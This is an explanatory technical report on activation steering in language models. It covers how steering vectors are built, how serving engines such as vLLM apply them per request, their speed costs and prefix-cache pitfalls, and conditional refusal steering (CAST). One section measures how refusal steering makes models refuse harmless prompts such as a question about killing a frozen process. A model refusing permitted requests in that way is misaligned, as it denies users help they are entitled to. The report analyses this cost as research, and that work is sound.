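# Switching steering vectors on and off in deployed language models, and how reproducible their effects are

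## What a steering vector is and what reproducible control means

A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to a language model's internal activations while it runs, to make a behaviour more or less likely, such as refusing a request, agreeing with whatever the user thinks, or answering in German. Steering leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Fine-tuning changes those weights, and prompting changes the input text. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) treats steering as another way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning and prompting, and describes its effect as local and reversible.

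How reliably a steering vector that worked once will work again depends on where in the model the operator adds it and how the model processes it afterwards.

### How a language model carries information

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To write an answer, the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

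Inside, the model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Every token keeps its own vector, at its own position in the sequence. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update in two steps. In simplified notation, with h for the vector at one position:

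h_mid = h + attention(h at this and all earlier positions)

h_next = h_mid + feedforward(h_mid)

Both steps add to h rather than overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all layers use to exchange information and that does no processing of its own. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final total into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

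Anything added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out, so a vector added once at a middle layer can still change the output. Ignoring normalisation, the vector directly adds the same amount to the final scores whatever the text. It also shifts the input to the later layers, which changes what they compute. This second effect depends on the text, so it can't be determined from the vector alone.

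Attention also uses stored results from earlier tokens. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token's state. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far and mixes their values in proportion to the match. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) shows that each step needs only the newest query, but needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. These keys and values do not change when new tokens arrive, because no token attends to later ones, so the software stores them for each layer in a key-value cache. *Caching*, a page in the manual of Hugging Face's Transformers library, explains that the 1001st token needs the same information from the first 999 tokens that the 1000th needed. The cache avoids recomputing this information but takes up memory. Some serving software also shares a prefix cache between requests that begin with the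 same text.

### The steering rule and the difference of means

The rule itself is one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, with the same number of entries as h, and α is the steering strength. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) gives the usual reading of the sign, in which a positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away.

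The most common way to obtain v is the difference of means:

1. Write a set of contrast pairs, each consisting of one text with the behaviour and one without it, as alike as possible otherwise.
2. Run every text through the model and record h at one layer and one position. The last token is a common choice because attention has by then given it access to everything before it.
3. In each pair, subtract the recording without the behaviour from the recording with it.
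4. Average the differences over all pairs.

A toy model with a residual stream only three numbers wide shows the arithmetic.

| | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| Pair 2 | (3, 0, 2) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, −2, 1) |
| Average | (2.5, 0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1.5, 1) | **(2, −1, 0)** |

The steering vector is v = (2, −1, 0). The third coordinate is 0 because the two pairs' differences there cancelled. Averaging is meant to remove accidental differences between the texts in each pair and keep the difference that the pairs have in common. With only two pairs, this cancellation is luck, but with hundreds we can reasonably hope for it.

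If a new request's state at the same layer is h = (1, 1, 4), steering with α = 0.5 changes it to (1, 1, 4) + 0.5 × (2, −1, 0) = (2, 0.5, 4). With α = −0.5 it becomes (0, 1.5, 4). A different request might start at (5, −1, 4), already far along the direction of v, and α = 0.5 would move it to (6, −1.5, 4). The same α shifts both requests by the same amount, but they end in different states. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this as one of the method's major limitations, because a fixed addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the strength may not fully determine what the model does.

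### Where the idea came from

The idea of moving a network's internal state along a meaningful direction is older than today's language models. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to image generators, where researchers changed a facial expression by shifting a point in the network's internal space.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, brought the term to text generation for the much narrower purpose of making a model produce one particular sentence. They froze a small GPT-2 model and used gradient descent to search for a vector of 768 numbers that would do this. Such vectors recovered their sentences almost perfectly when injected in the middle layers, but mostly failed at the embedding layer or just before the output. In an early rebuild test, they started the search from eight random points for each of 64 sentences,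 and for 63 of the sentences all eight vectors reproduced the text exactly. This test is easier than building a vector again from new examples, because the target sentence stayed the same each time. They also averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant-style reviews and, separately, those of 100 negative ones, then used the difference to flip the sentiment of other sentences, which is close to the later method.

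*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes Activation Addition, which removed the need for the search. The method runs a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through the model and subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt. In GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

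In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al.) objected that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Their method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), averages the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs. Each pair is one multiple-choice question written out twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the other answer. For example, one question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The two texts differ only in the answer letter, which is a single token, and the team recorded activations at that token.

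On Llama 2 13B Chat, a vector for corrigibility (accepting correction and modification) moved the average probability of the answer matching that behaviour from 0.57 without steering to 0.83 at a multiplier of +1 and to 0.45 at −1. A sycophancy vector made with the same recipe gave less control. Subtracting it lowered the average probability from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered it slightly, to 0.60.

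### Steering on demand

In on-demand steering, one loaded copy of the weights serves both steered and unsteered requests, and the operator (or the serving software) chooses whether to steer each request. At α = 0 the rule adds nothing, so h' equals h and the model runs its original computation. Panickssery and colleagues therefore use a multiplier of 0 as their unsteered baseline.

This holds for a fresh request, but a conversation already under way is harder to restore. Suppose an operator steers the first answer at the output of layer 13 and sets α to 0 for the second. The cache still contains keys and values for the first answer, and from layer 14 upwards the model computed them from shifted states. The model attends to these when it generates the second answer. Clearing the cache and recomputing it without steering would remove that trace, but the words of the first answer would stay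 in the text and still influence later output. Ostermann and colleagues remark that reversibility is often trivial to assess, because methods that leave the weights alone are easy to undo. They are right about the model, which is what their definition concerns.

The choice of token positions matters too. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector only at positions after the user's prompt, so the prompt's stored keys and values are the same as in an unsteered run. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) aims to follow the same method but adds the vector at every position, which changes the prompt's keys and values as well. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, also follow CAA but add the vector at the last token position. All of these experiments are called CAA, so a reader could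 not repeat any of them from the name alone.

### The operating point and the record of a run

The operating point is the combination of vector, layer, token positions and strength that an operator chooses before deployment and then keeps fixed. Finding one requires testing different settings. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with multipliers of −1 and +1 on 50 held-out questions per behaviour, and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. They then limited the range of multipliers because larger ones reduced the text quality of open-ended answers. Tan and colleagues ran their own sweep and chose layer 13 for the smaller Llama 2 model and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

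Repeating a steered run takes more than the operating point. Besides the full prompt, the record has to contain the following.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact version of the model's weights |
| Layer | Its number, and the spot inside it where the addition happens |
| Token positions | All positions, those after the prompt, or only the last |
| Vector file | The numbers themselves, including any rescaling |
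| Strength | The value of α, with its sign |
| Chat template | The marker tokens that the software wraps around each turn |
| Precision | The number format of weights, activations and cache, such as 16-bit |
| Decoding settings | Whether the software always takes the likeliest token or draws at random, and if so with what temperature and seed |

Several of these are easy to get wrong. Turner and colleagues add their vector to a layer's input, while other code adds it to the output, and the output of layer 12 is the input of layer 13. A strength of 2 is hard to interpret without the length of the vector it multiplies. Panickssery and colleagues first rescaled their vectors to a common size across behaviours, so their multipliers are not comparable with those applied to raw vectors. The chat template matters because, as Akar notes, the number of template tokens differs between models, which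 can change the best position for reading the activations.

The checkpoint also matters because a vector's coordinates have no meaning apart from the weights they came from. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two models could therefore behave identically and still need different steering vectors.

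### Three senses of reproducibility

*Rerun reproducibility* means getting the same output from running the same request again with the same settings. *Rebuild reproducibility* means getting the same vector, and the same effect, from building the vector again with new data. *Stability across settings* means that the effect stays the same when the prompt, precision, software, model version or conversation length changes.

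A hypothetical example shows how a vector's effect can be reproducible in some of these senses but not others. A company builds a vector to make medical answers more cautious. On its test questions, the share of cautious answers rises from 40% at α = 0 to 70% at α = 1. An engineer reruns the test on the same machine, with the software always choosing the most likely token, and gets the same answers word for word. A colleague rebuilds the vector from 200 new contrast pairs, and the new vector points in nearly the same direction and gives 69%. Then the product team rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. The unsteered share is still 40%, but the original vector now raises it only to 43%, so its effect is not stable when the prompt changes.

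Tan and colleagues built vectors under one prompt and applied them after inserting new instructions into the system or user message. Many vectors carried over reasonably well, but for several behaviours the effect was brittle under ordinary changes of wording. An effect can also be stable on average even when individual outputs can't be reproduced. If the software samples tokens without a fixed seed, the text differs from run to run, yet the average shift over thousands of requests may hold steady under every prompt the company uses. An auditor trying to reconstruct one bad answer would consider that a failure, though the product team probably would not mind.

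Published definitions tend to divide the subject differently. Ostermann and colleagues define reliability as stable behaviour under repeated trials, varied inputs and shifting conditions within a domain. This groups reruns with part of stability, while transfer to unfamiliar settings falls under generalisation. None of their eight criteria directly covers whether rebuilding a vector from new data produces the same vector. A claim that steering is "reliable" can therefore rest on any of several different experiments.

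## Storing vectors and serving them per request: engineering measurements

To steer only some requests, an operator has to keep the vectors loaded alongside the model and apply the right one to the right tokens. Storing the vectors takes very little memory. Applying them inside a fast server is harder, and the available tools handle this differently.

### The storage sum

The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, one steering vector takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or 8 KB. Storing a separate vector for each of the model's 32 layers takes 32 × 8 KB = 256 KB.

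The usual alternative is a system prompt, and the memory it needs is mostly key-value cache. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value, which Llama-3.1-8B divides into 8 heads (parallel parts of the attention computation) of 128 numbers each. One token therefore needs

2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KB

| Item | Memory | Multiple of one vector |
|---|---|---|
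| Vector for one layer | 8 KB | 1 |
| Cache for one prompt token | 128 KB | 16 |
| Vectors for all 32 layers | 256 KB | 32 |
| Cache for a 100-token system prompt | about 13 MB | 1,600 |

A published capacity estimate is roughly consistent with this calculation. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) gives a calculated limit of 15 requests of 4,096 tokens each for Llama-3.1-8B on an NVIDIA L4, a graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. At 128 KB a token, those requests need 7.5 GB, roughly what is left after the model's weights take up 16 GB.

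The factor of 1,600 overstates the prompt's disadvantage, though, because requests that begin with the same tokens can share one prefix cache. If 90% of every prompt is common text, the same calculation gives a limit of 139 requests instead of 15. vLLM, the open-source serving engine that most of the steering tools described below run on, shares the cache in whole blocks of 16 tokens. A 100-token system prompt fills six blocks, and each request stores its own copy of the remaining four tokens. With 100 requests running at once, the prompt then takes up about 0.6 MB per request instead of 13 MB. The requests can also share one copy of the vector, so it still takes up less memory than the prompt, but both are tiny compared with the weights.

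Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, objects to the common claim that steering is attractive because it uses few resources. He argues that a prompt's share of the memory shrinks as conversations grow. A 100-token prompt takes up 2.4% of the cache in a 4,096-token conversation and 0.6% in a 16,384-token one. Wu's absolute cache sizes are too low for a model like Llama-3.1-8B, because he counts a single head of 64 numbers per layer, but these percentages don't depend on the number of heads. He adds that vectors, unlike prompts, require extra files and integration work.

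Steering also adds negligible arithmetic. Scaling and adding a vector at all 32 layers takes about 262,000 operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model itself needs roughly 16 billion. Any noticeable slowdown from steering must therefore come from how the software organises the work.

### One steered request in a shared batch

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes how engines such as vLLM serve several users at once. They assemble a new batch for every pass through the model, mixing requests whose prompts are still being processed with requests whose answers are already being generated. The engine flattens the batch into one table, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension of the residual stream.

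Suppose requests A and C are mid-answer and contribute one token each, while B has just arrived with a six-token prompt and a setting that turns steering on.

| Row of the table | Request | What the software adds after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | nothing |
| 1 to 6 | B | αv |
| 7 | C | nothing |

B's vector can reach the server in different ways. With *vLLM-lens*, a vLLM plug-in developed by Alan Cooney and hosted in a UK government repository, the client puts the vector's numbers in the request itself, along with the layer, strength and token positions. The plug-in extracts them and sends them to vLLM's worker processes, typically one per GPU. In the *EasySteer* framework (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), the request gives the path of a vector file, a strength and a list of layers. IBM's plug-in, described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), reads the vector path, layers,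 method and strength from a configuration file, which a request can override. Anyone who later has to reconstruct an answer from a log that contains only a path can identify the vector only if nobody has overwritten the file.

Next the software has to find B's rows. vLLM keeps a list of boundaries, in this case 0, 1, 7 and 8, and a second list of the requests they belong to. vLLM-lens reads both and applies the steering to rows 1 through 6. On the following pass B contributes only one new token, so the boundaries become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and B occupies only row 1. If A then finishes, B may move to row 0. An error of one row on any pass would steer another request's answer. Blum and colleagues report that steering worked correctly in a test batch where different requests selected different interventions.

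The vector is usually added to a layer's output. EasySteer wraps each layer as the model loads and changes the hidden states the layer produces before the next layer receives them. When several vectors apply to the same position, the user chooses how to resolve the conflict, for instance by adding them all or by giving one priority, so this choice belongs in the record of the operating point.

When tensor parallelism splits a model across several GPUs, each GPU holds a slice of the weight matrices, and the GPUs sum their partial results so that each has a copy of the full residual stream. vLLM-lens adds the steering vector on every GPU, because adding it on only one would make the copies differ. It records activations on only one GPU, since the copies are identical. Adding the vector on each of four GPUs before they sum their results would apply it at four times the intended strength, with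 no error message.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, also build steering into tensor-parallel inference. Their system uses DeepSpeed, a library for spreading a model over several GPUs, and they ran it on four A6000 cards with models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They rescale each vector to length 1 and inject it after a layer's normalisation step, unlike EasySteer, which injects it elsewhere. They describe capturing activations for one request at a time, so they don't need to sort rows between users.

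The paper is useful as a description of a design, but its measurements don't establish how much overhead distributed steering adds. The headline speed-up of up to 41 times is for recording activations, against a baseline that reran the model for each layer. The team states that steering does not reduce throughput but gives no separate timing for it. One table caption still contains a reminder to replace dummy values with measured results, and the steering results list layers 35 and 62 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

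### Why CUDA graphs got in the way

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. In the simplest setup, the CPU launches each kernel separately, which takes time. Serving engines therefore record the whole series in advance as a CUDA graph and replay it without the CPU's involvement. They record one graph for each of a fixed set of batch sizes. Each replay uses the same kernels, table shapes and memory addresses as the recording.

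Research code normally steers through a hook, a Python function that runs when a layer finishes. A replayed graph contains only GPU operations, so no Python runs between layers, and the software can't stop after layer 13 to check whether B has steering switched on.

One option is to turn the graphs off and run in eager mode. Blum and colleagues measured the slowdown in two research libraries that do this, steering a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average time between output tokens was 154% longer with NNsight and 443% longer with TransformerLens than with unsteered vLLM. An operator could instead restart the server with a new graph each time a setting changes. Restarting took 28 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds for larger ones such as Qwen3-32B, and any request in progress lost its cache.

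The better solution is to record the addition in the graph and use a fixed piece of memory to mark which rows it changes. OrigaMI, the system that Blum and colleagues built on vLLM, keeps one bit for every combination of request and intervention. The engine sets the bits before each pass, and the steering kernel reads them and leaves rows with a 0 unchanged. The set of steered requests can therefore change from pass to pass while the recorded operations stay the same. An operator can also disable a whole intervention within microseconds, in which case its kernel doesn't run. With no steering active, OrigaMI's outputs matched those of ordinary vLLM token for token, as they should when α = 0.

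vLLM Hook made the same move between versions. Version 1, which IBM's team described in November 2026, builds steering into the CUDA graphs by default and keeps Python hooks as an option that works only in eager mode. EasySteer is harder to place. The sample code that Xu and colleagues print switches the graphs off, but Blum and colleagues also tested a newer EasySteer mode that uses them. In that mode simple steering with one vector runs inside the full graph. More complex interventions split the graph and run some Python between the parts, which lowered throughput by up to 39%.

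| System | Engine | How the operator or client sets steering | CUDA graphs | Published cost of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasySteer, by Xu and colleagues | vLLM | File path, strength and layers in the request | Off in the sample code; a newer mode uses them | 9% to 50% fewer tokens per second on long outputs |
| vLLM Hook v1, by Ko and colleagues | vLLM | Configuration file, with overrides per request | On by default | "Small", with no figure |
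| *vLLM-lens* | vLLM | The vector's numbers in the request | Not stated | None |
| System by Desai and colleagues | DeepSpeed | Vector, layer and strength set for the run | Not stated | No separate timing |
| OrigaMI, by Blum and colleagues | vLLM | Operator installs interventions in advance; a request can opt out | On | 1.2% more time per token for one layer |

These tools are all add-ons because vLLM itself offers no way to change the residual stream of a running request. Writing one takes some expertise. The developers' post *vLLM-Lens* says that vLLM's plug-in system is poorly documented and that coding agents struggle to reason about the engine's internals.

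### How much speed steering costs

EasySteer has the most detailed public timings. Xu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers, on mathematics problems using a single A6000 GPU. All the steering vectors were zeros, which take as much computation to add as any other numbers but don't change the model's answers. Steered and unsteered outputs therefore have the same length, so their speeds can be compared fairly. The test measures only how much the steering code slows generation and doesn't show how well steering works.

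The table gives tokens per second for outputs of up to 2,048 tokens. The batched figures are totals across all 256 requests, and the percentages are relative to the first row.

| Setting | Batched | Change | Single request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 4,308 | | 63.6 | |
| One layer | 3,936 | −9% | 51.9 | −18% |
| All 28 layers | 3,619 | −16% | 45.1 | −29% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 3,081 | −28% | 32.1 | −50% |

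Single requests lose about twice as large a share. A likely reason is that each pass through the model carries a roughly fixed overhead for the steering code, which a batch divides among 256 users. Model size probably matters too, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model finishes each layer quickly, so a fixed delay per layer is a larger part of the total than it would be for a 70-billion-parameter model. The percentages may therefore not apply to other models or cards.

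Blum and colleagues found much smaller losses with larger models. They tested nine interventions on models of 8 to 123 billion parameters, using A100 GPUs and enough traffic to keep the server full. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average, but that average includes some interventions that only read internal states. Throughput fell most with an intervention that changes the states at every layer. With six interventions active together on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, throughput was 9.7% below ordinary vLLM, and it returned to normal once the team switched all six off.

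Simple steering with one vector added similarly little overhead in OrigaMI and in EasySteer's CUDA-graph mode, both at a single layer and at all layers. So the larger overhead in EasySteer's own table probably comes more from its implementation and the small model than from anything inherent in steering.

*vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), a slide deck on the earlier version of IBM's plug-in, shows runtimes of 2.672, 2.712 and 25.122 seconds for Phi-3-mini. The first two appear to be vLLM without and with steering, and the third the same steering in Hugging Face's Transformers library. If so, steering added 1.5% to vLLM's runtime. This was a demonstration on one example, without the repeated runs needed to tell whether the 0.04-second difference is more than noise.

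The gap between 2.7 and 25 seconds also helps interpret the common claim that EasySteer is many times faster than older steering tools. With all layers steered and long batched outputs, EasySteer produced 3,619 tokens a second, compared with 653 for pyreft, a library for learned interventions, and 317 for repeng, a library for building and applying steering vectors. That makes EasySteer 5.5 times as fast as pyreft and 11.4 times as fast as repeng. (The paper's conclusion gives 10.8 and 22.3, which its own table doesn't support.) But both older tools run on the Transformers library, while EasySteer runs on vLLM, which without any steering is already 6.6 times as fast as pyreft and 13.6 times as fast as repeng in the same table. The whole advantage therefore comes from the engine, and EasySteer's steering code reduces it a little.

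EasySteer's lead is smaller on single requests, where batching no longer helps. Its 45 tokens a second is only 1.3 times repeng's rate and 1.6 times pyreft's. For someone who already serves a model on vLLM, the relevant figures are the 9% to 50% losses, because the comparison with pyreft and repeng matters only to someone who would otherwise use those tools.

### How a prefix cache can mix up steered and unsteered requests

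Prefix caching relies on the same text always producing the same keys and values, but steering can change them. vLLM uses a hash, a short fingerprint, to check whether it can reuse a cached block. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) lists the components of this hash as the previous block's hash, the current block's tokens, and some optional extras. The extras are the identifier of a LoRA adapter (a small set of additional weights that an operator can switch per request), hashes of inputs such as images, and a value called `cache_salt` that can accompany a request. The list does not include the steering vector or its strength.

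If a request steers every token position, including those of a long system prompt, vLLM stores the prompt's steered keys and values under a hash of the text. When a second user sends a request with the same system prompt and α = 0, the hash matches, so the engine loads the stored blocks instead of recomputing them. It adds no steering vector to the second user's tokens, but those tokens still attend to the steered prompt.

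If the unsteered request comes first, the steered request reuses the cached unsteered prompt and receives weaker steering than the operator tested. In both cases the log contains the correct text and α. The answer depends on which request arrived first, so a rerun on a freshly started server can give a different result even if every recorded setting is the same. According to the same paper, vLLM has enabled prefix caching by default since version 0.6.0, so this can happen to an operator who never chose to use it.

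The published descriptions of EasySteer, vLLM Hook v1 and *vLLM-lens* do not mention prefix caching. Their code may still handle it, perhaps by disabling the cache for steered requests, but operators can't assume that it does. The system of Desai and colleagues reuses the cache within a single generation, and their paper doesn't describe sharing it between requests. Only Blum and colleagues address the issue explicitly, listing as a limitation that OrigaMI can't apply different interventions to requests that share a cached prefix. A company that puts the same system prompt before every request therefore loses much of the per-request switching that OrigaMI otherwise allows.

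Two remedies follow from how the cache works, though none of these papers tests them. The operator can turn prefix caching off and recompute the prompt each time, or compute a `cache_salt` from the vector, layer, positions and strength, so that requests share blocks only if their steering is identical. Since each block's hash includes the previous block's hash, a salt in the first block separates all the later ones. Each steering setting then needs its own cached copy of the prompt. For a system prompt of 4,096 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, a copy takes 512 MB, so ten settings would need 5 GB, far more than the vectors themselves.

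A third option is to steer only after the prompt, as in the original CAA experiments, so that all requests can share the prompt's cache. A steered answer can still affect later turns of the same conversation.

An operator can test any of these remedies by starting a server, running an unsteered request and saving the probabilities of its first few output tokens. The operator then restarts the server, sends the same prompt with strong steering, and sends it again unsteered. A clear difference between the two unsteered results suggests a mix-up between the steered and unsteered requests, although tiny differences can have ordinary numerical causes.

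Larger installations also need the test run across machines. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes external stores that let many servers exchange cached prefixes. These stores use a lookup key separate from vLLM's local hash to determine which requests count as equivalent. Unless that key includes the steering setting, a steered prefix could reach another machine. The stored state also outlives the server process that wrote it, so restarting that server might not remove the problem. For the test above, the operator would have to empty the external store too.

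The cache can also lose steering that it should contain. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered a model by attaching Python hooks to vLLM 0.7.3, and warns that whenever the engine recomputed its cache, it rebuilt the states without the steering. When memory runs short, engines drop the cache of a request in progress and recompute it later. On a busy server, an answer could therefore begin under steering and continue with part of its history unsteered. A benchmark that sends one request at a time would be unlikely to trigger this.

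### Public use

The best-known public example of steering is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024 as a research demonstration. Anthropic had turned up an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into interpretable parts, rather than from a difference of means.

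In the more recent production cases that Blum and colleagues cite to motivate their system, operators read a model's internal states but don't change them. Google's Gemini deployment uses probes, small classifiers that compute a misuse score from the model's activations. Anthropic has evaluated cascades of such probes on production traffic, with the more compute-intensive checks run only on suspicious requests. A third system uses sparse autoencoders to detect leaks of personal information. Reading activations raises some of the same engineering problems as steering, such as finding one user's rows in a shared batch, but a probe doesn't change the residual stream and so can't contaminate a prefix cache.

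The documentation for the steering tools consists of benchmarks, example scripts and demonstrations. Xu and colleagues describe EasySteer as primarily a research tool, and IBM's team calls vLLM Hook a developer kit. Neither team names a public service that switches steering vectors on and off for its customers' requests. This is weak evidence of how common the practice is, because an operator can steer a model without announcing it and users would have no direct way to tell.

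## Deciding when to steer and for how long: experiments on timing and triggers

A server that can steer individual requests still needs a rule for deciding which ones to steer. An operator can turn steering on or off by hand, but researchers have also built triggers that do this automatically based on the prompt or the model's internal state. Most steering experiments add the vector at every token of the answer, but several from 2025 and 2026 add it only at the prompt or the first few tokens, because longer steering tends to reduce the model's general ability more.

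### Steering only when a condition is met

Adding a refusal vector to every request makes a model refuse harmless questions along with harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, describe a method called CAST that adds the vector only when the text meets a condition. Besides the ordinary steering vector v, its strength and its layers, CAST needs a condition vector c, a layer at which to check the condition, a threshold θ, and a comparison direction (above or below θ). It works as follows:

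1. Read the hidden state h at the checking layer.
2. Project h onto c, and compute the cosine similarity between h and this projection.
3. Compare the similarity with θ.
4. If it falls on the chosen side, add αv at the steering layers from then on, for the rest of the answer.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a vector and its own projection onto c, it simplifies to

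s = |h · c| / (|h| |c|)

In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the projection, which this made-up example leaves out. Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, c = (0, 3, 4) represents "harmful request", and CAST steers towards refusal when s is above 0.5.

| Request | h | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to break into a house | (2, 3, 6) | 33/35 = 0.94 | Steered, correctly |
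| The capital of France | (6, 2, −3) | 6/35 = 0.17 | Not steered, correctly |
| How to kill a frozen computer process | (6, 2, 3) | 18/35 = 0.51 | Steered: a false trigger |
| A scam email, described as a marketing exercise | (6, 3, 2) | 17/35 = 0.49 | Not steered: a miss |

The user with the frozen computer gets a refusal. No threshold gets all four right, because raising θ to 0.52 would prevent that refusal but still miss the scam, and lowering it to 0.48 would catch the scam but keep the refusal.

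To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts and paired each with an ordinary instruction from Alpaca, a public dataset. They then searched for the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold on which to steer that gave the highest F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the best combination was layer 7 and steering whenever the similarity was below 0.048. They tested the result on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts not used to build it.

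| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

CAST adds between 4 and 11 refusals per 500 harmless prompts. This is a good result, but about half of the test prompts were harmful, and the share is unlikely to be that high in ordinary use. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful and Hermes 2 Pro behaves as it did in the test, CAST would make it refuse 64 more harmful requests and about 139 more harmless ones. The harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the harmless training examples, so the rate of extra refusals could be higher for harmless questions that sound dangerous. Refusals only approximate how often the trigger fires, since a steered model may still answer.

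Operators can join several conditions with "or". They can also flip the comparison so that CAST steers the model on every subject except the chosen one, which could turn a general model into a health assistant that refuses other topics. Flipping worked better for distinct subjects, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions.

Later methods replace the simple on-off rule. *ALTSTEER* (2026) lists several, including AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength to the input, and SafeSwitch, which uses a trained probe as its trigger. ALTSTEER itself coordinates two vectors over the course of an answer, one for refusing and one for offering a constructive alternative.

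### Choosing the layers for each request

CAST controls whether steering is applied, but always uses the same layers. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) argue that the best layers vary by input. They tested this on yes/no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B.

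Their upper bound comes from brute force. For each question they tried all 4,960 ways of choosing three of the model's 32 layers and kept the set that most raised the probability of the answer showing the trait. This requires knowing which answer that is, so nobody could do it for live requests. Their deployable method needs no such label when it runs:

1. A separate embedding model turns the prompt into a vector, which the software compresses to 25 numbers.
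2. A small neural network reads these numbers and ranks the 32 layers by how much steering each one should help.
3. A classifier reads the same numbers and guesses whether "Yes" or "No" is the answer to aim for.
4. The software steers the top-ranked layer in a short trial run, then adds the next layer, and so on. It stops when the probability of the guessed answer no longer rises much, or when the output starts to break down, and keeps the best setting so far.

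The guess in step 3 doesn't change the sign of the steering vector. The software uses it only to score the trial runs.

With three layers always steered, the ranking recovered 93% of the upper bound's gain on Llama and 65% on Aya. These averages cover only questions where the unsteered model gave the target answer a probability below 99%. That excludes 42% of the Llama test questions and 80% of the Aya ones, so some of the Aya results rest on as few as eight cases for a trait. Individual results also varied a lot. For the trait "cognitive enhancement" on Aya, the method gained 2.5 percentage points, compared with an upper bound of 10.9.

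Adding step 4 kept nearly all of the gain and made the text more fluent. With this step, the method used an average of 2.6 layers for Llama and 1.8 for Aya. Before the answer begins, the full method requires one pass through the embedding model, one unsteered pass through the main model and up to five short steered passes. Training still requires labels, and Nelwan and Wicaksono trained separately for each trait and model.

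Their fixed-layer comparisons suggest why an operator might accept this drawback. One fixed choice of layers, made without labels, lowered the average probability of the target answer on three of the six Aya traits. Another, chosen using the test answers, turned 249 right answers wrong and 228 wrong answers right when it steered five layers. The per-request method never lowered the average for any trait below its unsteered level, although it did make some individual answers worse.

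### Steering only the prompt

Steering can stop before the answer begins and still affect it, because the model attends to the prompt's cached keys and values as it generates each token. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) call their version a prompt-only steering vector, or PrOSV. They learn the vector and its strength together by gradient descent, from 72 example answers per concept, instead of taking a difference of means. In their tests, steering worked best when applied to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, at a single layer.

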